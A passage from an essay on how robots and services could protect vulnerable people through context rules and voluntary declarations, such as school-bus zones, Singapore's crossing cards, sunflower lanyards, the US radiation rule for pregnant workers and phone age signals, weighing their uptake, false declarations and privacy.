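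The Austin school district proposed a cruder context-based rule, that Waymo stay off the roads while children were catching buses. The company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Koopman suggests a milder version, in which the cars would avoid bus locations shown in tracking apps. Either rule would work even if the software couldn't recognise a bus, though the district's would also take away a service that some parents may use for the school run.

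On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA has published no findings from the inquiry, which is less than a month old. The NTSB is also still investigating the Austin cases. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that these include one from 25 March.

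A robot in a health centre could respond to similar cues, for example by moving slowly outside the children's clinic. These cases suggest that its designers should extend the slow area some way beyond the clinic door and make sure no delivery deadline can override it. The cue still wouldn't help the four-year-old girl when she visits her grandfather on another floor.

### A card that buys more time

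Declarations can protect people wherever they go. One of the simplest schemes is Green Man+, which Singapore's Land Transport Authority introduced in 2009. An older or disabled pedestrian holds a card against a reader on the traffic-light pole, which extends the green signal by 3 to 13 seconds, depending on the width of the road. If the normal signal is timed for a walking speed of 1 metre per second, someone who walks at 0.7 metres per second needs six more seconds to cross 14 metres.

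The scheme avoids many of the problems of inference because it needs no camera and no estimate of how well a person walks. Older people can use the concession card they use for cheaper fares, so they have little extra to carry. If a fit 65-year-old uses the card unnecessarily, drivers wait a few seconds longer. The city has installed card readers at more than 1,000 crossings, which suggests that the system is practical, but there seem to be no published figures on whether it prevents injuries.

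It does leave out people who are slow but don't qualify, such as someone with a sprained ankle. Britain's Puffin crossings solve that problem with sensors that hold the traffic while anyone is still on the road, whatever the reason, so nobody has to declare anything.

### Beacons, lanyards and badges

In Busan, South Korea, a pregnant woman can carry a wireless beacon onto the metro. When she comes near a priority seat, a pink light beside it flashes as a signal for whoever is sitting there to give up the seat. The city tried this Pink Light system with 500 women in 2016 before introducing it more widely. It helps in the first three months, when a pregnancy doesn't show, and it spares the woman from having to ask. But passengers can still stay seated, and published evidence on how often they stand up is hard to find.

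The Hidden Disabilities Sunflower, which began at London's Gatwick Airport in 2016, is a green lanyard with a sunflower pattern. It signals that the wearer may need more time or help, without requiring them to prove or name a disability. This helps protect privacy and works well enough with trained staff, who can ask what would help. A robot that recognised the pattern couldn't determine from it whether to slow down, keep quiet or speak up.

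London's "baby on board" badges carry a more specific message, and they remove the doubt that stops some passengers from offering a seat to a woman who might not be pregnant. The badges still depend on someone noticing them. The best evidence comes from Transport for London's 2016 trial of a similar badge that reads "Please offer me a seat". About 1,200 people with disabilities or health conditions took part, and they reported easier journeys in roughly seven cases out of ten. The trial had no comparison group, and people who volunteer to wear a badge may be those most comfortable with it.

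The earlier schemes fail mostly because people are inattentive or reluctant. A robot would have one advantage over passengers, because it could be programmed to check for a beacon every time.

### A lower radiation limit on request

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for pregnant workers is the clearest legal example of a graded threshold based on a person's own declaration. An adult who works with radiation may normally receive up to 50 millisieverts a year. Once a woman declares her pregnancy, her employer must keep the dose to the embryo or fetus below 5 millisieverts for the whole pregnancy, and should keep it fairly even from month to month.

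The declaration must be voluntary and in writing, and must give the estimated date of conception. The Commission doesn't require medical proof. She can withdraw it in writing at any time, without giving a reason, and the ordinary limit then applies again. If she says nothing, the lower limit doesn't apply even if she is visibly pregnant. In its guidance, the Commission bases this rule on *Johnson Controls*, in which the Supreme Court left such decisions to the parents.

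The rule also says that if the fetus has already received more than 4.5 millisieverts when the woman declares her pregnancy, her employer must limit its additional dose to 0.5 millisieverts for the rest of the pregnancy. This is sensible, but it can't undo exposure from the weeks before she knew she was pregnant. A woman who expects to lose interesting work or overtime may also stay silent, in which case the adult limit still applies. Regulators accepted that risk so that employers wouldn't have to monitor women's bodies or question them about pregnancy.

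A robot's operator could copy most of this design. A nurse could ask for a wider passing distance for as long as she liked, and cancel the request without explaining. But a passer-by can't file a written declaration with every robot she meets, and the operator isn't her employer, so it can't collect one that way.

### Age signals from a phone

Phones are beginning to offer a more portable declaration. Since 2025, Apple has let apps request an iPhone user's age range without receiving a date of birth, and a child's parents can decide whether to share the range. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as signed in October 2025, requires operating systems to ask for an age or birth date when someone sets up an account, starting in January 2027. They must also send apps one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.

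This gives a chat service a simpler way to choose gentler settings than guessing a user's age from their writing. It also removes the developer's incentive to avoid learning the user's age, because the law treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing it. But the Californian law does not require proof of the date entered, and children have long entered false ones. In 2022, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had registered as adults.

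A parent who sets up the phone can prevent some of this. But the signal still describes the account's owner, so a six-year-old who borrows her mother's phone will register as an adult. Phone signals are also of little use to a robot in a corridor, because children whose heads are level with its bumper rarely carry phones.

### People who declare nothing

The old man in the corridor can't declare osteoporosis he doesn't know about, and other people would rather not disclose their vulnerability. A pregnant woman may fear that her employer will see the badge, and some women in Japan have stopped wearing a similar maternity badge because they worried about harassment. Many older people don't think of themselves as frail. A small child depends on an adult to declare for her, and a person with dementia may take off a lanyard that a carer put on.

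Even a popular scheme would therefore leave many people out, which limits what a robot can conclude from the absence of a beacon. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people who pass a robot in a health centre are vulnerable, and that 4 of those 10 carry a beacon and nobody else does. The robot can identify the 4 as vulnerable, but 6 of the other 96 people are vulnerable too. For someone without a beacon, the probability of being vulnerable has fallen only from 10% to just over 6%.

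The earlier calculation gave a cut-off of 0.1% for a broken hip, so the robot should still be cautious with all 96. It could treat the lack of a beacon as a sign of sturdiness only if more than 99% of vulnerable people carried one. So for serious harms, declarations can add protection to a cautious default but can't justify relaxing it.

A scheme with modest uptake is more useful for the chime, because the teenager probably knows that sudden noise hurts him, and he has a strong reason to carry something that prevents it.

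### False declarations and the direction of the lie

People have little to gain from asking a robot to be gentle when they don't need it. An operator can accept such requests without proof, as the radiation rule does, and lose only a few seconds each time someone abuses them. The main exception is a prankster who uses a beacon to delay deliveries for hours. The operator could handle this by letting the robot take another route.

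People have more reason to make a false declaration when it gets them something they want. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people in Britain reportedly bought sunflower lanyards to avoid wearing a mask. Lies about age usually put the person lying at more risk, because children claim to be older to get past a protection. It is reasonable to require stronger evidence for raising someone's threshold than for lowering it. This would put the burden of proof on healthy adults who want fewer restrictions rather than on the people who need protection.

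### Beacons that strangers can follow

A beacon that always broadcasts the same number lets anyone with enough receivers track its carrier around a city. Engineers can reduce this risk by changing the number regularly, as phones did every 10 to 20 minutes in the contact-tracing systems of 2020. But if the beacon also broadcasts "pregnant", changing the number doesn't hide that from a stranger nearby, who can read the message without knowing the number.

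An instruction such as "pass slowly" or "no sudden sounds" reveals less than a diagnosis, whether a person declares it or a robot transmits it. A card like Singapore's protects privacy further, because a reader can detect it only from a few centimetres away and the holder decides when to present it. However, people are unlikely to want to tap a card on a moving robot.

The person also has to remember to carry the device and keep it charged. If every manufacturer used a different beacon, a woman might need one for the hospital, one for the supermarket and another for the pavement. A common standard would fix this, though none seems to exist for requests to robots. But knowingly carrying a beacon comes closer to explicit consent under European law than walking past a camera does, provided that the robot is also safe for people who leave their beacons at home.

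### A robot that asks

The robot could instead ask people what they want. A home robot can ask once during setup and check again every few months. A question about behaviour, such as "Would you like me to move more slowly?", is much better than one about health. It doesn't embarrass a woman who isn't pregnant, and it also works for a man who has hurt his back but expects to recover within days.

Asking people works badly in a corridor, because two seconds is too short for a conversation and a hundred people a morning would soon tire of the question. If the robot asked only those who looked frail, it would still be inferring vulnerability, and everyone nearby would hear its guess. A spoken question could also startle the teenager as much as the chime does.

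A "gentler" setting that anyone could choose without giving a reason avoids most of these difficulties. The operator could put a large button on the robot and another at the entrance to each corridor, or let people choose the setting on their phones before they arrive. If pressing the button at the entrance slowed the robot for everyone in the corridor for the next five minutes, an onlooker couldn't tell from its movements who had pressed it, or whether that person was ill, pregnant or nervous.

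The weakness of any setting is that most people leave it alone. Some won't notice the button, and a four-year-old might press it repeatedly for fun. The default therefore matters most for safety, and the operator has to choose it with the old man who doesn't press the button in mind.

Requests can also conflict. If the teenager has asked for silence and a blind woman coming the other way has asked for a sound, the robot can't satisfy both while moving. It can pull over and stop before either reaches it, then quietly tell the woman where it is.
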